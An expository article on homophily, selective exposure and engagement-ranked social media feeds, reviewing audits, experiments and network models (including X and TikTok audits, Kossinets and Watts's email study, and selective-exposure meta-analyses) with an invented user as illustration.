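# Homophily, selective exposure and recommender feeds that learn from engagement

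## Homophily, selective exposure and the ranked feed

Homophily is the tendency for similar people to have contact at a higher rate than dissimilar people. Friends and colleagues tend to resemble one another in age, education and politics, partly because people prefer others like themselves and partly because they live and work among them. Selective exposure is a similar tendency to choose information that fits one's existing views over information that contradicts them. Scholars studied both long before social media existed.

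Platforms then added a ranker, a learned system that scores candidate posts for each user and orders the feed by score. On the large platforms, the score depends mainly on predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and shares. The ranker learns from what people pick and limits what they can pick from next. Many writers have concluded that people's habits and the ranking must reinforce each other until each user sees little except their own side. Audits and experiments up to 2026 support some of that reasoning and contradict much of it.

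Dana, an invented example, is a Democrat who has used X for years on its chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. She follows old classmates, people from work, two newspapers, a baseball team and some comedians. Most of the people she follows vote as she does, though she never planned it. She followed people she knew, and they tended to share her politics because of homophily. When she scrolls, she opens the articles whose headlines she agrees with and skips most of the others, which is selective exposure. She also watches the local television news most evenings.

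In early July she switches to X's ranked feed, which adds posts from accounts she does not follow. She sees fewer posts from newspapers and more from comedians and political activists. One evening she spends ten minutes replying to a stranger who mocked her party, and more strangers like that appear in her feed. By the end of August she has followed four activists on her own side. Her feed now has more of their posts, more conservative posts than in June, and more arguments.

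Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would have seen in each of X's chronological and ranked feeds in the summer of 2023. On average, news outlets supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

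Dana's August feed alone does not show how much of it came from each of her friends, her clicks and the ranker. Finding out requires examining each influence separately.

### The loop of three links

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, proposed a feedback loop with three variables: what a user engages with, what the feed shows and what the user thinks. What the user engages with affects what the feed shows, which affects what the user thinks and, in turn, what the user engages with next. For example, Dana reads posts by activists, so the ranker shows her more of them. If those posts harden her opinions, she becomes more likely to follow a few of the activists, and the cycle repeats.

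Stray and colleagues use "selective exposure" more broadly than most of the literature does, to mean any tendency to engage with some kinds of content more than others. A user may favour her own group over outsiders, mainstream work over obscure work, or sensational radical posts over moderate ones. Under this definition, the direction of the feedback loop depends on what the user tends to engage with. The familiar account of like-minded feeds covers only users who click on posts they agree with, whose feeds move towards agreement. The feed of a user who can't resist an argument may move towards conflict instead.

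The algorithm determines only how engagement affects what the feed displays. An engineer can change how much a reply counts, limit how many posts come from one source, or switch the ranking off. Whether Dana believes what she reads, and whether believing it makes her look for more, depend on her psychology, her family, the other media she uses and much else.

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested random delivery in place of the ranker in a trial covering 8 million users of a platform similar to TikTok in India. Exposure to hateful posts about minority groups fell by 27% and overall use of the platform fell by 35%, but users on random delivery shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they did see. Users who had shown more interest in such posts beforehand drove this result. They used the platform less and looked for the posts that the feed no longer showed them, so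 their demand persisted without the ranker.

The ranker still affects the human links. It suggests accounts for users to follow, and it brings some authors more attention, which leads them to write more of what earned it. Stray and colleagues class these as second-order effects because they change which posts are available to later feeds.

Researchers can isolate the effect of engagement on what a feed displays by using automated accounts, because a bot has no opinions to change. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 such tests in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. Each new account spent one day watching up to 400 videos aligned with one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Although both groups were treated the same way, accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations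 matching their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing party than the Republican accounts did. Bots watch more rigidly than people do, so these tests can overstate how much a feed adapts to its user.

The evidence for the loop as a whole is thinner. Stray and colleagues found support for each link in at least some setting, but the effects were often small, and the measures differed too much for the results to be combined. They also outlined a proper test. To study whether a video site pushes people towards violent extremism, for example, researchers would first build a single scale of how extreme a video is. They would measure engagement as the chance that a user watches at least two minutes of a video at a given point on the scale, display as the average extremity of the recommended videos, and users'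 attitudes through a survey of sympathy for political violence. They would then run experiments on real users over perhaps six months, varying what they ethically could. Gauthier and colleagues later came closer than most to such a test by recording feeds, attitudes and followed accounts in one experiment, but they did not vary attitudes independently to see how engagement changed.

Even a complete feedback loop need not produce extreme attitudes. In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, Trilling (2024) points out that the simplest models imply full radicalisation within a short time, but that this has not generally happened after many years of ranked feeds. He gives several reasons. Users get bored with recommendations that are too alike and go elsewhere. Attitudes can only become so extreme, and the tenth article on a subject moves a reader less than the first. Other people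 and other media also continue to influence users. Trilling acknowledges that disasters do happen, citing the links that researchers have drawn between social media and the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, but he does not think they are typical of such loops.

### Echo chamber and filter bubble

Public debate mostly uses two older metaphors. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001. The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" in 2011 to describe his fear that personalised search results and feeds would create "a unique universe of information for each of us".

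The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* makes a sensible distinction between echo chambers and filter bubbles. An echo chamber is a setting in which a person meets mostly views like their own and those views are reinforced, whatever the cause. A filter bubble is an echo chamber produced by a ranking algorithm without any active choice by the user. Someone who buys only newspapers she agrees with may therefore live in an echo chamber without being in a filter bubble.

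Scholars have not kept to this division, and their definitions classify the same person differently. In 2008, Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella defined an echo chamber as "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can both magnify messages and insulate them from rebuttal. Dana is not in one, because she hears rebuttals on the evening news. The media scholar Axel Bruns, whom Trilling quotes, defines both terms by how groups behave. An echo chamber forms when a group chooses to connect mainly with its own members, and a filter bubble forms when it chooses to communicate mainly with them. Neither requires an algorithm. By these definitions, the accounts Dana follows might put her in an echo chamber, but her arguments with strangers would keep her out of a filter bubble. Leysen and colleagues, in a 2022 definition that Stray and colleagues collected, describe a filter bubble as any decrease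 over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, on any dimension. By that definition, Dana has been in a filter bubble since July if losing her newspapers narrowed her range of sources.

The choice of definition also limits which data can show whether someone is in an echo chamber. Under Jamieson and Cappella's definition, data from one platform is not enough, because a person may encounter opposing views elsewhere. Researchers who applied this definition to news use in the United Kingdom estimated that 6% to 8% of the public were in partisan echo chambers, according to the Reuters Institute review.

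Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, sorted 129 studies and found that 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 offered little or no support. Researchers who looked for homophily in networks tended to find echo chambers, while those who measured the content people saw, or surveyed them, tended not to. This is roughly what one would expect, because a map of who follows whom will show clusters wherever people follow their friends, and a survey of all the media people use will include television news. The count of 76 against 26 is therefore a poor guide to how common echo chambers are. The field has not settled the matter since, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological isolation in online social networks*, still report no single accepted definition.

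### Narrowing, slant and hostility

When people complain about what algorithms do to political feeds, they may mean any of three outcomes. Narrowing means that a user sees less variety, and in politics this is usually because posts from the user's own side crowd out the rest. Slant is a push in the same political direction for all users, whatever their views. Hostility means that a feed is full of angry posts, either attacking the other side or coming from it.

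Homophily alone would only narrow what users see. A preference for similar others has no political direction, so it should move users further toward the side they already favor. It cannot explain why left-leaning and right-leaning users would both receive more posts from the right. It does not explain hostility either. A preference for her own side might explain why Dana sees a fellow Democrat's posts, but not why that person's insults would rank above their holiday pictures. It would also make her less likely to see the post from the stranger who mocked her party. A ranker can promote both the insults and the mockery because angry replies count as engagement.

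In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) found traces of all three outcomes on X. They ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from election day in November 2024. A language model controlled each account, using a persona with fixed political views. It chose whom to follow at the start, then browsed the ranked and chronological feeds in equal numbers of sessions. Because the personas were fixed in advance, the feed could not have shaped their politics, as it may partly have done for the real users in other studies. The table shows how each type of post's share of the feed changed when an account moved from chronological to ranked.

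| Type of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The ranker increased posts from the right for left-leaning accounts by almost the same margin as for right-leaning accounts. This is slant, because a ranker that simply matched posts to users would have shown left-leaning accounts more posts from the left and fewer from the right. Narrowing appears only in the 17% cut in left-leaning posts for right-leaning accounts. An auditor who tested only right-leaning accounts would have seen friendly posts rise and opposing posts fall, and could easily have reported a filter bubble.

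The 80% rise in toxic posts starts from a low base, since they made up only 3.9% of the chronological feed across all accounts. The classifier also detects abusive language of any kind, partisan or not. Polarizing posts, which set social groups against each other in moral terms, are a closer measure of political hostility, and they rose for both camps. The accounts were new, the weeks were unusually political, and the instructions encouraged each agent to like, follow or open replies at least once every five posts. The effect sizes may well differ for established human users.

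Among human users, the slant looks smaller when compared with the existing sorting. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. For Republicans and Independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Homophily would lead one to expect the large gap between the groups, which exists before any ranking. The ranker moved both groups' feeds to the right, which for Democrats meant slightly away from their own side. For posts by political activists, however, it favoured each group's own side.

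The clearest evidence on hostility comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked 806 users of Twitter (now X) to judge the top ten tweets from their own ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and the ranked political tweets expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about those opponents after seeing the ranked tweets. They also said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, which is evidence against treating engagement as a record of what people want.

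Milli and colleagues then re-ordered the same tweets by what each user said they wanted to see. Anger and partisan hostility went down, but almost entirely because this removed tweets from the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. By this measure, following users' stated preferences would have reduced hostility by showing them less from the other side. However, each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by engagement ranking. A larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other side that these users would have been glad to read.

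## How a mild preference for similar people segregates a network

Dana's friends may share her politics because she prefers people who agree with her or because of where she met them. Sociologists have been trying to separate these causes since the 1940s, when a team from Columbia University began asking tenants of American housing projects about their friends.

### Friends in Hilltown

Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay, *Friendship as Social Process*. They used interviews from two housing projects, which they called Craftown and Hilltown. Craftown housed about 700 white families in New Jersey. Hilltown was a low-rent project in Pittsburgh with about 800 families, roughly half of them black and half white. The researchers interviewed one member of almost every household for about four hours and asked, among other things, for the names of their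 three closest friends.

Lazarsfeld and Merton distinguished status homophily, which is friendship between people who share a social characteristic such as race, sex or education, from value homophily, which is friendship between people who share opinions. Almost all the close friends in their data were of the same race and sex. To study values, they asked residents of Hilltown, a housing project, whether black and white people should live together in such projects and whether the two groups got along in Hilltown. "Liberals" said yes to both, "illiberals" said no to both, and "ambivalents" opposed shared housing but said the two groups got along.

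Among white residents, liberals named other liberals as friends 43% more often than chance, and named illiberals 53% less often. Illiberals named one another 30% more often than chance. The ambivalents, the largest group, neither favoured nor avoided anyone.

The essay did not treat this as proof of the proverb. Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019), in *Homophily*, point out that Lazarsfeld and Merton called "do birds of a feather flock together?" a "familiar and egregiously misleading question". The reason appears in an unpublished 1949 manuscript by Merton, Marie Jahoda and Patricia Salter West, who thought that homophily appeared under some social conditions and not others, so a single answer for all traits and communities would be false. In a footnote to the essay, Lazarsfeld and Merton added that homophily was a descriptive term for a correlation between the traits of friends, and that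 it left the cause open.

Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) argue in *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* that later network scientists were less careful and turned a conditional finding about one housing project into an axiom. Anyone who starts from that axiom, they argue, will see segregation as the natural result of people liking their own kind. Their example is a leading textbook that describes racially uniform neighbourhoods as an effect of homophily but omits the zoning laws and mortgage rules that kept black families out of white areas. Even inside Hilltown, the managers housed black and white families in separate buildings, except in one, where they separated them by floor.

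Albrecht and colleagues also found in Merton's archive that the original evidence was thin. Lazarsfeld and Merton left out the black residents' answers because too few of them were illiberal or ambivalent to allow a comparison, but their own result for white illiberals came from 12 friendships where chance predicted 9. The analysis of values also left out more than half the friends residents named, because those friends lived outside the project and nobody had interviewed them.

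This is a good reason not to use Hilltown as evidence of value homophily. It does little to weaken the evidence that friends' traits are correlated, because many researchers have since found the same correlation elsewhere. The criticism matters most when someone infers from the correlation that people prefer others like themselves. Albrecht and colleagues accuse the standard review on homophily of making that inference, but the review mostly attributes homophily to where people live, study and work.

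### More than chance

The review *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) starts from the fact that some homophily would exist even if people chose their friends at random. In a town where 90% of residents are Protestant, about 90% of a Protestant's friends would be Protestant too. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and anything above it inbreeding homophily.

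In the United States, people associate with others of their own race far more than chance would predict. In one national survey, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named one of another race. Random choice would have produced more than seven times as much mixing. Among schoolchildren, the gap grows with age. Third-graders had about two thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would predict, and middle-schoolers had 10%.

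The sociologist James Coleman published an index in 1958 that takes out the baseline. Let H be the share of a group's ties that stay inside the group, and w the group's share of the population. The index is

(H − w) / (1 − w),

which is the excess over chance divided by the largest excess possible. Suppose that 40% of a town's residents are Democrats and that 70% of their friends are Democrats as well. The index is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Friendships in the town look as they would if Democrats reserved half of theirs for each other and drew the other half at random. An index of 0 means no more in-group ties than chance would produce, and 1 means no ties to outsiders at all. A negative index means that members have more ties to outsiders than chance would produce.

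The index depends on the population in which w is measured. Suppose these Democrats make all their friends at work, in offices where 70% of the staff are Democrats. Measured against the office, w is 0.7 and the index falls to 0, because the office's makeup accounts for the whole excess. This is induced homophily, which arises because the people one can meet are already similar. Choice homophily comes from preferring similar people among those one could meet. Inbreeding homophily can include both, as McPherson and colleagues stress, so a high index for a whole town is weak evidence of what its residents prefer.

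Many friendships begin in shared settings. The sociologist Scott Feld found that 68% of the relationships in a study of northern California began in an organised setting, such as a workplace or a club. These ties were twice as homogeneous as chance would produce. Schools have a similar effect on children's friendships, since 88% of third-graders' friends were in their own grade.

Adults tend to associate with people who share their political leaning, but McPherson and colleagues could not tell whether politics itself or other traits associated with it brought them together. Dana's coworkers, for example, may share her education and neighbourhood, and those may explain why they vote as she does.

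Ties between dissimilar people also tend to end sooner. Children drop friends of another race or sex more readily than friends who resemble them, and members who differ most from the rest of a voluntary group are the most likely to leave it. A network could therefore become more uniform over time even if people met a balanced mix of others. McPherson and colleagues judged this effect somewhat weaker than the sorting that happens when ties form, though they had few studies to go on because most researchers had observed each network only once.

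### Thirty thousand e-mail users

In *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, Kossinets and Watts (2009) observed ties as they formed. They obtained a large American university's e-mail logs for one academic year (270 days), which recorded about 7.2 million messages among 30,396 students, staff and faculty. The logs held no message text, but Kossinets and Watts could match them to records of each person's characteristics and courses.

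They counted two people as connected if each had written to the other within the past 60 days, and rebuilt the network for each day. They scored every pair's similarity from 0 to 6, with one point each for matching in sex, age, status (such as undergraduate or professor), academic field, year at the university and whether they came from the United States. They used records to identify shared classes, and treated two people as sharing some other group if both had received at least 140 of the same bulk e-mails in a semester.

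They then estimated how much each extra point of similarity changed the odds that an unconnected pair would form a tie by the next day.

| Pairs compared | Odds of a new tie, per extra shared trait |
|---|---|
| All unconnected pairs | × 1.89 |
| Pairs five or more steps apart in the network | × 2.02 |
| Friends of friends | × 1.26 |
| Pairs who share a group | × 1.03 |

Across all pairs, people who matched on everything were about 50 times as likely to connect as people who matched on nothing. Among friends of friends, the ratio was only about four, and among people who shared a group, similarity hardly mattered. Groups still contained a wide mix of people, so members could have chosen similar ones, which suggests that their preference for similarity was weak.

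About 60% of new ties formed between friends of friends and 30% between people who shared a group, with some overlap. Someone two steps away in the network was about 30 times as likely to become a contact as someone three steps away. Similar people connected so often mainly because they already shared friends or groups.

That leaves the question of how they came to be close. A student might join a club because she expects to find people like herself there, and her preference would then be behind friendships that seem to come from the club. Kossinets and Watts therefore also analyzed the earlier step, in which two people gain a mutual friend. Among all pairs without a mutual friend, each shared trait raised the odds of gaining one by 55%, but it made no difference among pairs who already shared a group.

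Joining groups followed a different pattern. Among pairs who had no group in common in the autumn, each shared trait multiplied the odds of having one in the spring by 2.6. Among pairs who already shared a group, each shared trait still raised the odds by 26%. So similarity continued to influence which groups people joined, though not necessarily because they wanted similar company. For example, two second-year chemists will end up in the same laboratory course whether or not they prefer to be with other chemists.

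Kossinets and Watts concluded that choice and induced homophily reinforce each other over many rounds of tie formation. When two similar people connect because of a slight preference, their friends, who tend to resemble them, become closer in the network and more likely to meet. Some of those friends then connect too, which brings their own friends closer together. After enough rounds, even a weak preference could produce a strongly sorted network. Kossinets and Watts inferred this from the pattern of new ties and did not measure homophily building up over the years. They said simulations would be needed to show how weak the preference could be and still have this effect.

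The study has other limits. The records did not include race or income, which people may care about more than academic field. People at the university also had fairly similar levels of education, which would make choice look less important than it is elsewhere. Similarity had a much smaller effect on whether ties ended than it did in the school studies. Each shared trait lowered the odds that a tie would lapse by only 3%, and it had no effect among people who shared a group.

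### What friends of friends do to a preference

A toy calculation can show how the compounding works and where it stops, though it does not describe any real network. The members of two equal-sized groups replace their ties in rounds, always choosing from friends of friends. Each person gives a similar candidate weight p and a dissimilar one weight 1 − p. With p = 0.6, someone who has one candidate of each kind picks the similar one 60% of the time.

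Let s be the share of ties that currently stay inside a group. A friend of a friend belongs to one's own group if both steps stay inside it, which has probability s², or if both steps cross between groups, which has probability (1 − s)². The chance that a candidate is similar is therefore

q = s² + (1 − s)²,

and after people have chosen, the new in-group share is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The calculation starts with s = p, the share that the preference would produce if everyone met at random. For p = 0.6, q is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so slightly more than half of candidates are similar before anyone chooses. The new share is 0.312/(0.312 + 0.192), or about 0.619. Repeating the step gives the figures below.

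| Round | In-group share, p = 0.6 | In-group share, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 61.9% | 76.3% |
| 2 | 62.7% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 94.4% |
| Eventually | 63.4% | 100% |

The two preferences differ only a little, but one network settles close to where it began and the other splits in two. A network splits when p exceeds 2/3, a preference of two to one. Suppose the groups have nearly separated, and only 1% of ties cross between them. The path to a friend of a friend has two steps, and either can cross, so about 2% of candidates are outsiders. A two-to-one preference for similar people halves that share, returning it to about 1%. With a weaker preference, ties between the groups recover, and with a stronger one they dwindle every round until none are left.

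Meeting through friends does not segregate a network unless people also prefer similar people. With no preference (p = 0.5), a network's share of ties inside groups falls from 80% to 68% after one round and 56% after two, moving toward an even mix.

The two-thirds threshold comes from a fuller model in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018). Triadic closure means that two people connect because they have a contact in common. At each step of the model, a randomly chosen person meets a candidate, who is a friend of a friend with probability c and otherwise anyone in the network. The probability that the person accepts depends on whether the candidate is similar. After accepting, the person drops an old tie at random. The toy case sets c to 1. Real values are lower, although platforms that suggest following friends of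 friends presumably raise them.

Chance meetings limit segregation. If one in ten candidates in the toy case came from the whole network, the in-group share for p = 0.7 would stop at about 88% and the groups would stay connected. Kossinets and Watts suggested the same reason why their university had not split into separate cliques. A few ties always formed between distant people, and many staff had to write to colleagues unlike themselves to do their jobs.

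The toy case also assumes that the two groups stay symmetric. Asikainen and colleagues found that this symmetry can be unstable. In simulations with c = 0.9 and p = 0.6, in-group ties first rose quickly in both groups, within a few replacements per tie. Then one group slowly became a core whose members were tied mostly to each other, while members of the other group also had most of their ties to the core. Members of this second group still preferred their own kind, but the friends of their friends were mostly core members. The groups were the same size, and which one became the core was random.

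For some values of c and p, the model has more than one stable state, and the network's starting point affects which one it reaches. A network that has become segregated may then stay that way even after its members' preferences weaken. Asikainen and colleagues take this as a reason to intervene early.

The model can also estimate how strong a preference must be to explain real networks. Among American political blogs in 2005, Coleman's index was 0.81 for both liberals and conservatives, so about 90% of links stayed within the same camp. That split would require a preference of nine or ten to one if bloggers had found each other at random, but only about two to one if they had found each other entirely through existing links.

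The true figure could lie anywhere between those estimates, because nobody knows what share of the links formed through existing ones. When all meetings go through friends, a preference much above two to one leaves no links between the camps in the model, so the lower estimate could hardly have been higher. Both estimates assume that the network had reached a steady state. Still, the gap between them means that a count of who links to whom can overstate people's preference for their own camp several times over.

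Not every network showed amplification. In a network of mobile phone calls grouped by sex, where Coleman's index was 0.10 or less, the estimated preference barely changed with c. For men, the larger group, the implied preference was slightly stronger when the model included friends of friends, so the existing network may have hidden some of that preference.

### Similar before the tie or because of it

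All these calculations treat people's traits as fixed. Kossinets and Watts could do that because friends don't change each other's age or sex, and seldom change each other's academic field within a year. But friends can change each other's opinions. Dana may have found friends who were already Democrats, or she and her friends may have become Democrats together.

In Lazarsfeld's 1954 account, shared values make company rewarding, and rewarding company produces shared values. He expected friends who disagreed about race either to come to agree or to drift apart. But the Hilltown team had interviewed everyone only once, so he had to imagine what happened before and after the interviews.

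Researchers who followed adolescents over time in the 1970s concluded that friends were alike in school achievement and marijuana use more because they had chosen similar friends than because they had influenced each other. McPherson and colleagues thought the same was almost certainly true of political views. They added that people overestimate how much their friends agree with them, because friends avoid subjects on which they differ. A survey that asks Dana how her friends vote would therefore find more homophily than one that asks the friends.

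In 2011 the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that even repeated observation is not generally enough to tell homophily from contagion. Their paper, *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, concerns unmeasured traits that affect both whom people befriend and what they do later.

Suppose Dana and a classmate became friends partly because both grew up in union households. The classmate joins a political campaign in March, and Dana joins in September. A researcher who knows only about the friendship and the two dates will probably conclude that the classmate persuaded her. But their upbringing could have led each to join, at different times, even if they had not spoken since school. Over thousands of such pairs, what one friend does will predict what the other does next, although nobody has influenced anybody. Comparing friends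 with strangers doesn't show whether friends influenced each other, because strangers are less likely to share an upbringing.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a trait for choices that spread by copying. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who copied their neighbours' choices in a network already sorted by some fixed trait. The choices came to line up with the trait, although the trait had no effect on what anyone chose.

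A researcher can correct for upbringing by measuring it, but only if the measurements capture everything about it that affects both friendship and politics. Otherwise the answer depends on assumptions about how influence works that the researcher cannot test with the data. Random assignment avoids this problem. When a university assigns roommates by lottery, upbringing cannot affect who lives with whom, so if roommates' opinions grow more alike than those of students who don't live together, living together is the likely cause.

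## How far people choose agreeable information and avoid the rest

Dana's friends share articles that suit her politics, so most of what she reads would lean her way even if she opened everything they sent. Selective exposure is the further lean that results when she chooses articles she agrees with and skips others. Researchers have tried to measure it since 1940, and for decades they disagreed about whether people had much of a preference for agreeable information.

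### From Erie County to cognitive dissonance

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed about 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November 1940 to study how a presidential campaign changes votes. Only about 8% had switched from one party to the other by October.

*The People's Choice* (1944) explained this partly by what voters had read and heard. About two thirds of those who backed the same party throughout had seen more of their own side's campaign material than of the other side's. The people who followed the campaign most closely had already decided how to vote, so speeches and articles mostly reached voters who needed no persuading and gave them more reasons for their choice.

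The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people seek agreeable information to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort they feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done. Someone who has just bought a car and then reads that the model often breaks down can ease the discomfort by reading favourable reviews and skipping the bad ones. Under the theory, a buyer who feels no discomfort has no reason to prefer either kind of review, and one who feels a great deal may even look for more bad ones, because selling the car has become the easiest way to end it.

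Joseph Klapper applied these ideas to the media as a whole in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He argued that newspapers and broadcasts usually reinforce people's existing opinions and seldom convert anyone. In his view, people choose what agrees with them, interpret the rest to suit their views, and remember the parts that fit. Their families and friends also hold them to the group's opinions.

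In *Selective Exposure to Information*, Sears and Freedman (1967) asked whether people had any psychological tendency to prefer information that supported their views. In a review two years earlier, they had accepted that the information people get usually leans towards their own views. They called this pattern de facto selective exposure and attributed it to people's surroundings, which supply more agreeable information than disagreeable. When experimenters let people choose freely between supportive and opposing information, the results contradicted the preference as often as they confirmed it.

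Their distinction resembles the one between choice homophily and induced homophily. A voter may hear mostly Republican arguments because she likes them or because she lives among Republicans, and a survey of what she has heard cannot show which. Both causes can also operate at once. *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (Repetto, 2023) treats segregation and personal selectivity as joint reasons why people's political views stay consistent and often polarized.

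### What people choose when both sides are on offer

Interest in selective exposure faded in the 1970s, then recovered as researchers ran better experiments. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies from 67 reports, covering just under 8,000 people. In a typical study, participants gave an opinion or made a decision, such as whether a defendant was guilty. They then chose what to read from a list of titles, half of which supported their opinion or decision. Because the experimenters offered both kinds equally, the participants' surroundings could not explain their choices.

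On average, people preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations. Hart and colleagues convert this to odds of 1.92 to one, so someone choosing between two articles would take the agreeable one about 66% of the time. Dolores Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people would seek out the other side close to one time in three.

The preference varied a great deal with the circumstances. The table applies the same conversion to some of the other averages.

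| Circumstances | Preference (standard deviations) | Would take the agreeable article of two |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
| Issue touches lasting values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue does not | 0.24 | 61% |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded participants | 0.11 | 55% |
| Participants unsure of their view | 0.45 | 69% |
| Participants confident in their view | 0.23 | 60% |
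| Articles come from inexpert sources | 0.00 | 50% |
| Agreeable information is more useful | 0.54 | 73% |
| Opposing information is more useful | −0.39 | 33% |

Hart and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to people's wish to defend their views. People who are unsure of an opinion avoid good arguments against it more than confident people do, because they find those arguments more threatening. An article by a novice offers little threat or comfort, so readers don't prefer the ones that agree with them.

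The wish to be accurate, or at least well prepared, can counteract the preference for agreeable information. In a 1964 experiment by the psychologist Lance Canon, some participants expected to debate an issue and others to write in support of their own view. Confident participants who expected a debate chose more opposing information, since they would need to answer it. Unsure participants who expected a debate still favoured agreeable information, but much less than those who expected to write.

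The reversal in the last row of the table comes from only 11 of the 300 groups of participants that Hart and colleagues compared, and the two rows on open- and closed-mindedness come from six each. University students made up 84% of the groups, and the median study dated from 1981. The few groups that included other adults showed a stronger preference, as did studies of political questions (0.46). The preference also tended to be stronger when people had more articles to choose from. So 66% may be too low for an adult choosing among hundreds of political posts.

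Two to one was also the preference at which the toy network in the previous section began to split. Choosing articles in an experiment does not have the same cumulative effect, because one choice does not change what the experimenter offers next.

### Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement

Someone who picks the more agreeable of two articles may be seeking agreement or avoiding disagreement. Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, separated these motives by letting people choose as many stories as they wanted. In early 2005 he recruited 727 readers through two partisan news sites, AlterNet on the left and WorldNetDaily on the right. Each reader saw the headlines, sources and short excerpts of five current stories on an issue such as gay marriage, and ticked the ones they would like to read. On separate scales from 2 to 10, they then rated how much they expected each story to support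 their opinion and how much they expected it to challenge that opinion. Afterwards they had 15 minutes to read the stories they had chosen.

The odds that a reader would tick a story rose by about 28% with each extra point of expected support and fell by about 6% with each extra point of expected challenge. The second effect was small and only marginally significant. Aversion to the other side should have been easy to find in this group, because they already got news from partisan sites and three fifths called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national share.

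After opening a story, readers spent longer on it if it contained opposing views. Garrett estimated that a reader would spend about twice as long on a story rated most challenging to their views as on one rated least challenging. A story rated most supportive would hold them only about 17% longer than one rated least supportive. Because readers gave these ratings after they finished, slow readers noticing more opposing points may explain some of the effect. Readers' expectations beforehand did not predict how long they would read.

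Garrett gives several reasons why partisans might read the other side closely. People tend to accept arguments they like and look for flaws in those they don't, and finding flaws takes time. They may also want to prepare a rebuttal, as Canon's debaters did, or to be seen as understanding why others disagree. None of these reasons requires an open mind, so Dana could spend four minutes on a conservative column and come away more certain that it was wrong. A ranker that counts viewing time would still record this as interest.

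These were news stories, and the stated preferences that Milli and colleagues collected suggest that people may be less tolerant of hostile posts. Someone can be willing to read an opponent's argument but prefer not to see their insults.

### Choosing by the name of the source

Readers often decide what to open based on little more than the news organization's name. Iyengar and Hahn (2009), in *Red Media, Blue Media*, tested how much the name alone matters. In spring 2006 they randomly assigned each of 383 current news stories the logo of Fox News, CNN, NPR (American public radio) or the BBC. Of the 1,023 registered voters who took part, 772 saw headlines with logos and 251 saw the headlines alone. For each of six subjects, from the Iraq war to travel, participants picked one of four stories or clicked "Can't say".

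Republicans picked a story with a CNN or NPR logo only about 10% of the time, when they would have done so nearly 25% of the time if they had no preference among the four news sources. Democrats avoided Fox about as strongly but had no favourite among the other three. The division was widest for political news, but the Fox logo also nearly doubled Republicans' interest in stories about travel and sport. For stories on race relations and the Iraq war, the division was wider among people who followed politics closely.

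This looks more like avoidance than Garrett's results do, partly because the design made participants who wanted a Fox story pass over the other three. Choosing a source also differs from choosing a story, because a news story often contains points that favor each side, and a reader who selects it gets both. Garrett expected people to pick a source that almost always agreed with them over one that almost never did.

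Iyengar and Hahn predicted that people would come to rely on their preferred sources out of habit, and that more choice online would produce a less informed and more polarized electorate. Records of what Americans read online soon afterwards showed much more mixing. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used browsing data from 2009 to estimate who else visited the news sites people read. On the sites the average conservative visited, 60.6% of the other visitors were conservative, compared with 53.1% on the sites the average liberal visited. People who visited strongly conservative sites were also more likely than the typical online news reader to visit the *New York Times* site, and people who visited strongly liberal sites were more likely to visit Fox's.

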